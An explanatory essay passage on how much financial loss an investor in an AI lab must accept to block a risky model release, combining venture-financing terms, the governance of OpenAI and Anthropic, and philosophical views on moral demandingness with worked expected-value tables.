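# How much an investor must lose to block a risky AI decision

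## What investors can block at an AI lab, and what it costs them

AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, need enormous sums for chips, data centers and staff, and they raise much of that money by selling shares. A large investor often gets more than a claim on future profits. It may get votes, the right to appoint a director to the board, or a consent right, which is a contract term that requires the lab to ask the investor's permission before taking certain steps. Any of these is a veto if it lets the investor stop a decision.

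An investor who uses a veto to delay a new model can lose money, because the lab loses sales and its rivals gain ground, which hurts everyone who owns shares. When the model would put other people at risk, this raises the moral questions of how much the investor must be willing to lose to stop it and when an investor who does nothing is free of blame. Philosophers have argued for decades over how much morality can require of a person, and lawyers over whose interests investors may serve, but no settled body of work combines the two for AI labs. Any answer has to apply general ethics and investment law to the case, and it depends first on what investors can actually stop.

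### How an investor gets a veto

Venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young private companies, usually buy preferred stock, a class of shares with rights that ordinary (common) shares lack. The law firm Gunderson Dettmer (2025) explains that the terms are fairly uniform in the United States because lawyers base most deals on forms published by the industry's trade body, the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA). A lab raising billions will negotiate its own terms and keep many of them secret, so the forms show only what is normal.

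The September 2023 version of NVCA's model charter, the *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation*, lets preferred holders elect a set number of directors on their own, and only they can remove those directors without cause. The company also needs the consent of a stated share of the preferred holders to merge, wind itself up, amend its charter, issue new shares that rank equal with or above theirs, pay dividends, borrow above an agreed limit or change the size of its board. An optional clause voids any of these steps taken without that consent. The drafters added it after a Delaware court in 2010 let a company's notes stand even though the company had issued them in breach of an investor's consent right. The court thought money would compensate the investor well enough.

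The consent threshold is often more than half of the preferred stock. But according to Built In's *Founders' Cheatsheet*, lead investors sometimes insist that the required majority include their own vote, which gives them a veto even when they hold much less than half. With this veto, a fund that owns a tenth of a company can block its next round of financing.

Investors can also block some decisions through a director who represents them. The model investors' rights agreement in NVCA (2024) includes an optional list of matters that need the vote of the investors' director or directors: hiring or firing executives, material changes to the annual budget, large strategic partnerships, and the sale or licensing of important technology. The last item comes closest to a product decision, but it exempts ordinary product sales and licenses. Earlier wording covered entering "new lines of business",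 which might have included an unusual release, but NVCA replaced it with the budget test because it was ambiguous. An investor's director could therefore object to a release that needed unbudgeted money, but would have no special power over the release itself. Directors also owe legal duties to the company and all its shareholders, whereas a shareholder may generally use a consent right in its own interest.

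Neither list mentions releasing a product. Some investors negotiate for more. In a 2024 opinion about the investment bank Moelis, a Delaware judge cited the legal scholar Gabriel Rauterberg's finding that some shareholder agreements let even minority holders veto firing the chief executive or changing lines of business. But an investor's usual veto over a risky model is indirect. The investor withholds consent to something else the lab needs, such as a sale of new shares or a restructuring, until the lab agrees to a delay. Microsoft, for example, could withhold consent to OpenAI's 2025 restructuring.

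An investor can also withhold its own money. Under the updated NVCA (2025) model agreement, the company must offer new shares to its major investors first, in proportion to what they already own. The parties often waive this right and bargain over how to divide the shares, but it still gives existing investors a negotiating position in later rounds. The right ends when the company lists on a stock exchange. NVCA (2025) also added terms for financing in stages, in which investors release money over time or as the company reaches milestones.

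A safety test could in principle be such a milestone, but the known examples at AI labs are commercial. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published its financing contracts in October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets and that Amazon's funding depends on computing capacity. A lab on those terms that postpones a release may earn less and so unlock less funding.

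Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, argues that informal levers of this sort, above all control over capital and computing power, can matter as much as formal rights. How much they matter depends on how badly the lab needs the money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. One investor's refusal to invest more would have little effect on a lab with that much cash.

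### Who can stop a release at OpenAI and Anthropic

Under the arrangements published as of December 2026, no single outside investor can stop a release at either of the two best-known labs. Both are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Both give the strongest powers to people who are supposed to put that purpose ahead of returns.

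OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, took this form in October 2025. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the shares and can appoint and remove every director of the company. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how OpenAI decides whether to release a model. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the model and recommends safeguards, and then the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone designated in his place decides whether it is safe enough. Under a memorandum that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order changes to safety procedures and can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

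The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board. Most of the foundation's other directors are less independent because, as Fried and Reiter point out in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, the foundation has put all but one of its directors on the company's board. They also read the company's rules as requiring its directors to disregard investors on safety and security matters, so an investor who wanted to stop a release would have to persuade the committee like anyone else. It is unclear whether the committee would use its power against Altman, because OpenAI's earlier board dismissed him in 2023 and he was back within four days.

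Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026. Its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), confirms the main features of its voting structure. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects and removes a majority of the directors, in practice four of seven. The seven founders jointly hold one special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Strategic business partners mostly hold non-voting shares.

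The trust's control has limits. *Anthropic上市在即* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese report on the filing, says that for one of the trust's four seats, the board's nominating committee can refuse the trust's choice and put the matter to an employee vote. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust with the employees' support.

The trust also has no direct vote on a model release, but it can choose directors who would stop company decisions. Bilanz's German article *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says the trust can stop those decisions, which seems right mainly in this indirect sense. A separate company policy governs the release decision itself, according to Sharma's *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (2026). Under that policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgment on whether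 the risk assessment and deployment plan are adequate. The policy requires approval from both the board and the trust only when the case for going ahead leans heavily on the argument that Anthropic's systems add relatively little to the risks other developers already pose. Stokel-Walker could not tell from the prospectus who would have the last word on a powerful but dangerous model.

Investors had slightly more power before the listing, when holders of voting preferred stock elected one director, Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital. However, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found that by October the charter gave that director few special powers. Fried and Reiter, writing in May 2026, also described a "kill switch" that let a large majority of shareholders end the trust. It would have been useful to investors who thought the trust too cautious, but not to one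 who thought the company was taking too much risk.

An outside shareholder's remaining power is to sue if someone breaks the trust agreement. Sharma reports that an investor or group must hold at least 10% of the relevant voting power for a full year before suing and keep it throughout the lawsuit. The calculation excludes the trust's shares and the founders' special share. Non-voting shares presumably do not count toward the threshold either, which would make it harder for the strategic partners to qualify. Anyone who first bought at the listing cannot complete the year before November 2027. Even a shareholder who met every condition could only enforce the trust's terms, not veto a decision.

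Real vetoes are therefore likelier at private labs with ordinary venture terms, where consent to a financing or a merger still means something.

### What a veto costs

The most obvious cost to an investor is lower returns. Sharma suggests that boards calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before they approve a launch, including continuing computing bills, obligations to customers, and the effects on cash and employees' pay. An investor bears these losses in proportion to its stake. Losses can continue after the delay if customers switch to a rival and stay there.

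Some investors would worry less about the share price than about their business relationship with the lab. Weiss observes that big technology companies typically invest in AI startups for strategic reasons, such as early access to new technology and talent or new markets for their own products. Several of Anthropic's backers also sell it computing power. An investor of this kind that blocked a release would risk its partnership with the lab, and possibly a large customer.

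An investor that blocks a lab's decision can also expect disputes, including with fellow shareholders who want to sue it. Unilever, the consumer-goods company, faced similar disputes when it was the party overruled. In 2021 the independent directors of its subsidiary Ben & Jerry's, who had a contractual right to protect the brand's social mission, announced over Unilever's objections that they would not renew the license of their Israeli licensee. Unilever then faced lawsuits, counterboycotts and divestment by several US states.

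An investor that withholds money to stop one release may also lose its say over the next. The NVCA forms include an optional "pay-to-play" term, which converts some or all of an investor's preferred stock into common stock if the investor does not take part in a later round. Another optional term ends that investor's right of first offer. Even without these terms, founders who remember the episode can look for friendlier investors.

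The cost of a veto is the difference between what the investor ends up with and what it would have had if it had not acted. Suppose a lab's shares fall by 10% after a veto, but would have fallen by 4% anyway because a regulator was about to delay the same release. The veto cost the investor 6%. If extra testing makes the model sell better, that gain reduces the cost. The price the investor paid for its shares is irrelevant. A fund whose shares are now worth ten times what it paid still loses money when a veto lowers their value, though it can arguably bear the loss more easily.

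### Required, permitted, excused

Moral philosophers distinguish acts that morality requires from acts it merely permits, and they call acts that are admirable but not wrong to leave undone "supererogatory". Most people would put giving up one's life to save two strangers in this group. Strict consequentialists, who hold that the right act is always the one with the best results overall, think the sacrifice is required. Many of their critics reply that a moral view cannot reasonably require so much. The demandingness of a moral view is how much it requires people to give up for the sake of others.

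The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* argues that only losses to the person who has a duty count toward how demanding it is. If someone may decline to save two strangers, the strangers' deaths do not make that permission demanding on them, though their deaths are the reason for thinking there was a duty to save them. Similarly, an investor's own loss might release it from a duty to use its veto. Other shareholders' losses are harms to other people, which must also be weighed but don't show that the duty is too demanding on the investor.

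Views that cap how much an agent must sacrifice imply a cost limit, the largest loss the agent must accept to prevent a given harm. If an investor lets a dangerous release go ahead because blocking it would have cost more than the limit, its decision is justified, and it has done nothing wrong. If blocking the release would have cost well under the limit, but the lab hid the test results and the investor had no way to learn of the danger, failing to block it was wrong, but the investor is excused, meaning that it is not to blame. According to the encyclopedia entry, the philosopher Richard Arneson uses a similar distinction to defend demanding views, on the grounds that people may do wrong quite often without deserving blame.

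An investor whose only excuse for not acting was ignorance has to act once it learns the facts, but one with a justification can keep refusing for as long as the cost of acting stays above the limit.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a fund owns 10% of a private lab worth $50 billion, so its stake is worth $5 billion. The lab wants to sell new shares to pay for releasing a powerful model, and the sale needs the fund's consent.

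If the release goes ahead on schedule, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that it kills a million people. Multiplying the deaths by their probability gives 100 expected deaths. A delay for further testing would halve the risk, which would save 50 expected lives. The fund cannot be sure of getting the delay, however, because the lab may find a workaround, a way to carry out the blocked decision without the fund's consent. It might, for instance, pay for the release out of revenue. Put the chance that the veto holds at 50%. The expected number of lives the veto saves is then

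1,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 25.

Trying to block the decision cuts the lab's value by 10% whether or not the veto holds, because the fight scares off customers and new investors. Shareholders lose $5 billion in total, of which the fund loses $500 million.

Two variants keep everything the same except the risk.

| Chance that the release kills a million people | Expected deaths with no delay | Expected lives the veto saves | Cost to the fund | Cost per expected life saved |
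|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 25 | $500 million | $20 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 250 | $500 million | $2 million |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 2,500 | $500 million | $200,000 |

"Expected lives" is an average over possible outcomes, and it can mislead. In the first version, the chance that the veto prevents the disaster is only 1 in 40,000, so the fund will almost certainly give up $500 million when nobody would have died anyway. At the highest risk, the chance is still only 1 in 400.

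A disaster would presumably wipe out the fund's stake too, so the veto also protects the fund's own money. That protection is worth about $125,000 in the first version and $12.5 million in the last, too little to change the result. The example's other simplifications matter more. It leaves out any good the model would have done during the delay, treats the fund as one agent spending its own money, which few funds are, and assumes that everyone agrees on the odds. At a real lab, the fund and the founders would probably argue first about the size of the risk.

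## First view: almost any financial loss must be accepted

In the worked example, the fund gives up $500 million and saves, on average, 25, 250 or 2,500 lives, depending on how dangerous the model is. On the most demanding view of its duty, the fund may not count its own loss as more important than an equal loss to someone else. It must accept the loss whenever the harm it can prevent is worse, and very few financial losses are worse than hundreds of deaths.

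### Singer's pond and Unger's car

The best-known argument for this view comes from Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), which he wrote while millions of refugees from East Bengal lacked food and shelter. Singer imagines someone walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. The passerby ought to wade in and pull the child out, even though his clothes will get muddy. Singer thinks this follows from the principle that people ought to prevent something bad if they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. He also gives a moderate version, which doesn't require them to sacrifice anything morally significant. Singer believes the strong version and offers the moderate one only to show that even people who reject the strong one would have to change how they live.

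On Singer's account, a sacrifice has comparable importance if preventing the harm would cause something else about as bad, involve an act that is wrong in itself, or mean giving up a moral good of similar weight. Money as such is not on the list. The fund's $500 million matters only because of what it would have done, whether that was paying pensions, financing a drug company or buying one of the partners a third house. (A promise to clients might count separately, since breaking a promise can be wrong in itself.)

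Singer also argues that neither distance nor the presence of other people who could help weakens the duty. The fund therefore has the same duty even though the victims of an AI disaster would mostly be strangers to it and other shareholders might also be able to withhold consent. The duty does depend on what others will actually do. If another investor is certain to block the financing, the fund does not need to take a loss to block it too.

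Critics reply that the pond case differs from famine relief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the usual differences: the child is close by, the rescuer can see who needs help, and nobody else can provide it. Some philosophers conclude that the passerby has a special duty of emergency rescue, which is stronger than the general duty to do good. A veto has something in common with both cases. As in famine relief, the people it would save could be anywhere, and nobody can identify them. But often only one investor holds the consent right, just as only one person is walking past the pond.

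A bigger problem is that muddy clothes cost little. Even if someone should ruin a pair of trousers to save a child, it doesn't follow that anyone must lose a fortune. The philosopher Peter Unger supplied a case with a much larger loss, which Singer retells in *The Singer Solution to World Poverty* (1999). Bob, who is close to retirement, has put most of his savings into a rare Bugatti that he cannot insure. He sees a runaway train heading for a child and can throw a switch to divert it onto a siding, where it will destroy the car. He leaves the switch alone, the child dies, and he enjoys the car and his financial security for many years. Singer expects most readers to think Bob acted very wrongly, and Unger thinks so too.

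Bob is a better model for an investor than the man at the pond, because he stands to lose an investment. He would also lose most of what he has in order to save one child, while the fund would lose a tenth of one holding. If Bob was obliged to throw the switch, it is hard to see why the fund could refuse to lose $500 million to save 250 lives.

Most people nonetheless judge those who ignore a charity's appeal less harshly than they judge Bob. In *Living High and Letting Die*, Unger (1996) attributes this leniency to distracting psychological tendencies rather than people's basic values. An investor might be especially prone to these tendencies, since the loss would appear in its accounts and the people it saved would never know. But Unger's explanation is a little too convenient, because he trusts the harsh judgment about Bob and explains away the lenient one about the charity, and someone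 who started from the lenient judgment could do the reverse.

### Kagan's challenge

The philosopher Shelly Kagan defends the view another way in *The Limits of Morality* (1989), by asking what could justify a limit. According to the encyclopedia's summary, he observes that all moral views include some duty to promote the good impartially. He argues that anyone who wants to weaken that duty needs a reason, and that none of the reasons offered is good enough.

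One proposed reason for limiting what morality can demand is that people naturally care most about their own projects, and morality should reflect this. Another is that a person's time, body and property would not be his own if he had to give them up whenever someone else could benefit slightly more. Kagan suspects that such arguments are just the claim that there is a limit, put in grander language.

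Kagan also thinks that appeals to the size of a loss justify too much. Samuel Scheffler proposed letting people multiply the weight of their own interests by some fixed number. Kagan replied, as Sobel recounts in *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection*, that the multiplied interests would then justify causing harm as well as allowing it. Suppose honest safety tests would cost the fund $500 million by delaying the release. Hardly anyone thinks the fund may have the results falsified to avoid that loss. If the same loss does excuse the fund from blocking the release, something other than the amount must explain the difference.

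The proposed reasons for a limit also fit individuals much better than funds. A fund has no body, family, or life for morality to take over. The people behind it do, but a wealthy partner whose share of the loss is $5 million can usually go on living as before, and an extra dollar does less for someone who already has many. The loss may be serious for pensioners whose savings are in the fund, so the argument for accepting almost any loss is strongest against investors managing their own fortunes.

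Kagan's challenge rests on the debatable assumption that a limit is unacceptable until someone explains it. Many people are more confident that they need not die to save two strangers than they are of any theory about why, and that is a reasonable ground for resisting Kagan. It helps an investor less, because the confidence concerns people's lives, and probably few people are as confident that they need not give up a tenth of an investment.

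### Putting a price on the veto

To apply this view, the fund needs a way to compare money with lives. Regulators use the value of a statistical life, the sum they treat as worth spending to prevent one expected death. They estimate it from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk, or from the extra wages that dangerous jobs pay. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

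At $10 million per life, the fund's $500 million is equivalent to 50 lives. The fund therefore doesn't have to block a release if blocking it would save an expected 25 lives, but must if blocking it would save 250 or 2,500.

This leaves out the other shareholders, who lose $4.5 billion. Someone who weighs everyone's interests equally cannot count the fund's loss and ignore theirs. If the veto destroys the whole $5 billion, it has to save at least 500 lives to be worth it.

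| Chance that the release kills a million people | Expected lives the veto saves | Must the fund block, if only its own loss counts (50 lives)? | Must it block, if the full $5 billion is destroyed (500 lives)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 25 | No | No |
| 1 in 1,000 | 250 | Yes | No |
| 1 in 100 | 2,500 | Yes | Yes |

The answer for a 1 in 1,000 risk depends on where the money goes. If customers do without the model during the delay, the value is destroyed. If they buy a rival's model, the rival's shareholders gain what the lab's shareholders lose, so the $4.5 billion no longer counts and the fund has to block the release. The fund's own $500 million has also moved to the rival, so strictly an impartial judge would not count that either, and the fund would have to act even to save 25 lives. In practice, some of the value would move and some would be destroyed. At $10 million per life,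 250 lives are worth $2.5 billion, so the fund must block the 1 in 1,000 release unless more than half of the $5 billion is destroyed. Blocking may also remove less of the danger if customers switch to a rival's model that is no safer.

The official US figure is higher than $10 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year, compared with $9.1 million for 2012. Using $14.2 million lowers the thresholds from 50 and 500 lives to about 35 and 352, but doesn't change any answer in the table. The answers would start to change only if a life were valued at more than $20 million.

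The choice of method matters more than the exact figure. The value of a statistical life reflects what people of ordinary means pay for their own safety. Losing a dollar reduces a very rich investor's well-being less than theirs, so on Singer's strong principle the investor's $500 million might be equivalent to far fewer than 50 lives. It could also be equivalent to far more if the fund would otherwise have given all its gains to a charity that saves a life for every $10,000, though few funds could honestly claim this. In that case, the $500 million would save 50,000 people, and blocking the release would be a mistake even at 1 in 100.

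### What society should spend

Economists have applied the same kind of reasoning to whole countries. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) begins with Covid-19, when the United States lost economic activity worth about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. To someone whose life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death would be worth $100,000, which is more than average GDP per person.

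Jones then models a typical American who divides income between consumption and reducing a single, one-time risk of extinction. If *s* is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk, the best choice satisfies

*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of remaining life.

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests 0.01 as a cautious figure. He takes the risk to be 1% and values remaining life at 180 times a year's consumption. Multiplying the three figures gives 0.018, or about 1.8% of GDP a year.

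In his full baseline, Jones assumes that spending is more effective. The risk is 1% over ten years, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending one year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Because all of these inputs are uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations that drew them from wide ranges. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, typically because the risk was low or spending did little to reduce it. With the other baseline assumptions unchanged, the best amount is zero if the risk is 0.1%. None of these calculations places any value on future generations.

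In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley estimate that a specific package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters would cost the US government less than $400 billion over a decade. They estimate that it would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points, saving about 181,500 American lives on average. They do not count lives saved abroad. They use a low value of $7 million per life and a steep discount of 7% a year over the full decade, in case the benefit arrives only at the end, and still value the package at $646 billion. At most $10 billion of the cost is for AI safety and governance. The result depends heavily on the 0.1 points, which they defend as a low bar but do not derive from evidence about each measure.

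Neither estimate was meant for a private investor. When a government pays for safety, the taxpayers who bear the cost also benefit, whereas the fund would pay $500 million and receive almost none of the benefit. That difference does not matter on the impartial view, but it matters a good deal to people who think morality has to leave them some room for their own interests. Still, the estimates undermine the assumption that if a risk were worth paying to avoid, someone would already have paid. Jones notes that AI labs do not bear the huge costs their decisions impose on others, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research.

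His earlier work also gives investors a reason to be cautious about blocking a model. He found that society may be right to accept fairly large risks from AI if it also lowers death rates. Suppose the delay held up medical advances that would have saved 400 people. Since the fund's veto has an even chance of holding, it would lose 200 lives in expectation. At a 1 in 1,000 risk, the veto's net benefit would drop from 250 lives to 50, which is no more than the fund's own loss is worth. An investor who accepts the impartial view therefore has to weigh the model's benefits to people as well as its risks.

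### Whether this asks too much

Critics of consequentialism would call this too demanding. Sobel tests that objection with an example. Joe has two healthy kidneys and could live a decent but reduced life with one. Sally will die unless she gets one of his. Many people think it would be admirable of Joe to donate, but he doesn't have to because he would lose so much.

Sobel points out that if morality lets Joe keep his kidney, Sally loses her life, which is a greater loss than a kidney. If the complaint were only about the size of the loss, hers would be stronger than Joe's. People who press the objection on Joe's behalf must already believe that a loss morality requires someone to bear counts for more than a loss it allows someone to suffer. Sobel concludes that the objection can't justify this belief, because the objection depends on it.

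The encyclopedia's reply relies on its point that only losses to the person who has a duty make that duty demanding. It adds that the objection need not depend on a distinction between causing harm and allowing it. The duty not to kill is very demanding on someone who can save his own life only by killing an innocent person, even though it only requires him to allow his own death.

This reply seems right about the meaning of "demanding", but it doesn't answer Sally, who can still ask why Joe's loss should matter more than hers. An investor who says that a $500 million loss is too much to ask has a weaker case than Joe, since it isn't giving up a part of its body and hundreds of people may be at risk. It needs a positive argument for a limit, and the size of the loss alone doesn't provide one.

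In response to the objection, Singer accepts that few people will do everything they ought to do, and he does not treat this as evidence against the duty. His position is consistent, but it is hard to use as a standard for blame. If nearly everyone falls short of the duty, we learn little about a particular investor from the fact that they do too.

### Tiny chances of enormous harm

Multiplying deaths by their probability creates a different problem when the harm is very large, because even a tiny risk can then justify a huge financial loss. Suppose the disaster would kill all 8 billion people alive instead of a million, and the veto still removes a quarter of the risk on average. Destroying $5 billion is worthwhile if it saves 500 expected lives, which it does once the chance of extinction reaches 1 in 4 million. The chance that the veto prevents the disaster is then 1 in 16 million.

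Few people would call Bob a monster for leaving the switch alone if throwing it had a 1 in 16 million chance of saving everyone on Earth and would otherwise only wreck his car. Yet throwing it would save 500 lives on average. Counting future people makes the problem worse, because there could be so many of them. Shulman and Thornley warn that policy based on the overwhelming importance of future generations would require extreme sacrifices from people today for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would not accept. They prefer ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which avoids the problem mainly by relying on what people will pay for their own safety.

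Ignoring all small probabilities would be a mistaken response to this view. Even the fund's 1 in 40,000 chance of preventing the original disaster is not negligible. On the road-death figures that Shulman and Thornley cite, an average American faces about that much risk of dying in traffic every ten weeks, and people routinely buy safer cars because of it. A cutoff would also be easy to abuse. If investors could ignore any risk below 1 in 10,000, a lab could make a hundred releases, each with a 1 in 20,000 risk, for a combined risk of about 1 in 200.

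Airbags, however, protect millions of drivers, so they are almost certain to save some lives, whereas the fund would take one large loss that will almost certainly prevent nothing. Defenders of the calculation can answer that many investors will face many such decisions, and that a policy of blocking dangerous releases may be worthwhile overall even if most vetoes achieve nothing. This answer works reasonably well for risks of 1 in 1,000 but badly for 1 in 16 million, since humanity would have to face that choice millions of times before the average was a useful guide.

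Weak evidence is probably the better reason to set aside the most extreme cases. No safety test can distinguish a 1 in 4 million chance of extinction from a 1 in 400 million chance, yet the fund's duty would depend on the difference. Blocking a release might also increase the risk slightly, for example by letting a more careless lab take the lead, and nobody can measure that chance either, so the fund's decision would depend on guesses. A claim that a release has a 1 in 100 chance of killing a million people is also uncertain, but that chance is large enough for evidence to help in judging it. Testers can check, for instance, whether the model helps people make weapons or whether its safeguards fail.

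### Demands that add up

Labs release new models every few months, so an investor who blocks one risky release may soon face another. The encyclopedia compares this kind of situation to a long row of ponds, each with a drowning child. Any one rescue is easy to justify, but someone who makes them all has no time left for anything else.

Suppose the lab keeps proposing releases with a 1 in 1,000 risk, and each attempt to block one cuts the lab's current value by 10%. After ten attempts, the fund's $5 billion stake is worth about $1.7 billion. If only the fund's own loss counts, each veto easily passes the test. Together, the ten vetoes save 2,500 lives in expectation and cost the fund $3.3 billion, or about $1.3 million per life.

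Each veto shrinks the fund's stake, so the next one costs less. The eighth costs about $239 million, equivalent to 24 lives. By then the fund would have to block even a release with a 1 in 10,000 risk, because blocking it saves an expected 25 lives. The fund could have allowed that release at the start. The more the fund has already given up, the less it takes to oblige it to give up more, which is the opposite of what most people believe about sacrifice.

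The encyclopedia discusses two ways to avoid such results. One is to cap what a person must give up over a whole life, but then someone who had reached the cap would not have to spend even $1 to save a drowning child. The other is to let people weigh their own losses more heavily as those losses accumulate, so that each sacrifice has to achieve more than the last. A strict follower of Singer would reject both, and Sobel would again object that excusing the rescuer leaves the people who are not saved with a greater loss.

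The impartial view has some limits. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that a society facing several possible catastrophes should not necessarily prevent them all, even if preventing each one would be worth the cost on its own. Large expenditures change how much a society can afford, so it has to consider them together. One fund's losses are too small for this to matter much to society, but it would apply if investors across the industry repeatedly blocked releases.

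Even on the most demanding view, a fund could also be justified in letting some risky decisions through to preserve its influence. Singer accepts that people who exhaust themselves helping others may end up doing less good. Similarly, a fund that loses its consent rights or board seat in a dispute over a minor risk can't block a much worse release later.

Saving influence for later is also an excuse that is always available. Singer answered a similar excuse from people who would not give to private charities because they wanted governments to take responsibility. He said it was up to them to show how refusing to give would make governments do so. A fund that is saving its influence should likewise be able to say what kind of release it would block, and why it expects to still have the power to block it when the time comes.

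## Second view: the required loss is limited but grows with the harm

Most people believe they may, within limits, care more about their own lives and money than about a stranger's. On the second view, an investor may likewise refuse to block a dangerous release if blocking it would cost too much, but the more people are at risk, the more the investor must be willing to lose. Singer's strong principle, by contrast, gives the investor's own loss no extra weight.

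### Scheffler's multiplier

Scheffler (1994) sets out the best-known version in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, first published in 1982. He starts from the fact that people care about their own projects far more than an impartial ranking of outcomes would justify. Under consequentialism, they should give each project only as much energy as the ranking supports. Scheffler thinks a moral view can avoid that demand by including an "agent-centred prerogative", which permits each person to give his own interests a certain proportion more weight than other people's.

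As a formula, someone may refuse to prevent a harm when

multiplier × own loss > good he could do for others.

The higher the multiplier, the more a person may keep for himself. The formula can permit him to refuse a loss, but it never requires him to. If he bears the loss anyway and makes things better overall, he does something admirable that was not required.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with a multiplier of up to ten. Scheffler gives no figure. He says in a footnote that anyone who holds a view like his has to decide how much extra weight to allow, and whether some sacrifices are so great that morality can never require them.

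With a multiplier of 10, the fund's $500 million loss counts as 500 lives instead of 50. The fund therefore must veto the release only if it has at least a 1 in 100 chance of killing a million people.

| Multiplier | Lives the veto must save before the fund has to act | 1 in 10,000 risk (25 lives saved) | 1 in 1,000 risk (250 lives saved) | 1 in 100 risk (2,500 lives saved) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
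| 1 | 50 | May refuse | Must block | Must block |
| 2 | 100 | May refuse | Must block | Must block |
| 10 | 500 | May refuse | May refuse | Must block |
| 100 | 5,000 | May refuse | May refuse | May refuse |

The middle case depends on whether the multiplier is above or below 5, and the most dangerous one on whether it is above or below 50. (Scheffler's exact wording compares the overall difference between two outcomes with the agent's sacrifice. That counts the fund's loss on both sides and raises the threshold at a multiplier of 10 from 500 lives to 550.)

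The table assumes that somebody else gains what the other shareholders lose. If their $4.5 billion disappears instead, the loss cancels out 450 of the lives saved. The fund must still block the release with a 1 in 100 risk at a multiplier of 10. But if the risk is 1 in 1,000, the veto would in that case do more harm than good, and the fund would not have to use it at any multiplier.

Scheffler also requires the agent to compare refusing with every better option, including the cheap ones. Suppose in the middle case the fund could make its consent conditional on two weeks of extra tests, which would cost it $50 million and save 100 lives on average. Ten times that loss is equivalent to only 50 lives, fewer than the tests would save. So the fund may decline to use its veto, which would cost it $500 million, but it has to ask for the tests.

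Scheffler rejects a simpler limit on morality's demands, under which people must do whatever is best for everyone half the time and may do as they like the other half. This would split each person into a perfect consequentialist and a perfect egoist, with no moral limits on the egoist. An investment firm that runs one ethical fund and exempts its other holdings from moral scrutiny does roughly this. Under his rule, the ethical fund would not excuse the firm from considering a veto at an AI lab it owned through another fund.

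### Why the multiplier might rise with the loss

A constant multiplier gives strange results for either severe or minor harms. With a multiplier of 10, a person would have to die to save eleven strangers, which many people find too demanding. A multiplier of 1,000 avoids this, but then the person could refuse to endure a headache to spare 900 others the same headache.

The philosophers Tim Mulgan, Frances Kamm and Theron Pummer therefore let the multiplier grow with the size of the loss. Mulgan's *A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory* (1997) presents this as a repair to Scheffler's account. For example, the encyclopedia suggests that the multiplier might be five for a headache and twenty or thirty for the loss of one's legs or life. There may be losses, such as being tortured to death, that nobody has to accept however many people it would save.

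The change fits Scheffler's own reason for the permission. If morality has to leave people room to pursue their projects, a loss that ends those projects should count for more per dollar than one they will hardly notice.

The threshold therefore depends on who bears the fund's loss. If a hundred wealthy partners share it, their multiplier should be near the bottom of the range. With a multiplier of 3, the threshold is 150 lives, and the fund must block the 1 in 1,000 release. If the whole loss fell on one person and ruined him, the multiplier might be 30, which would raise the threshold to 1,500 lives. He would still have to block the release at 1 in 100.

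A rising multiplier also lets people change the answer by splitting the decision. Suppose the fund can delay the 1 in 1,000 release only through ten weekly votes, each of which costs it $50 million and saves 25 lives. At a multiplier of 3 for small losses, the fund must cast every vote, since each loss counts as only 15 lives. At a multiplier of 10 for the whole $500 million, it could have refused the delay, since the loss would count as 500 lives and the delay would save 250. It makes sense to judge the ten votes together, but it isn't always obvious in advance which decisions belong together.

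The more basic weakness is that nobody has derived the multiplier from a principle. Philosophers choose it to match their judgments about particular cases, and they disagree about those cases. A fund that favors a multiplier of 10 and a critic who favors 3 will reach opposite conclusions about the middle case, and Scheffler's theory gives neither a way to persuade the other.

### What a bystander owes

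We can instead leave out the multiplier and ask directly what sacrifices people think a rescuer must make. Barry and Øverland (2011), in *How Much for the Child?*, deny that someone must give up a great deal even to save a child who is about to die in front of him. They defend a principle they call Moderate, which says that a person ought to prevent something very bad from happening to someone else if the sacrifice is moderate relative to what the other person stands to lose. They don't think there is an exact limit on the required sacrifice, but a rescuer should probably give up a finger and doesn't have to give up a leg.

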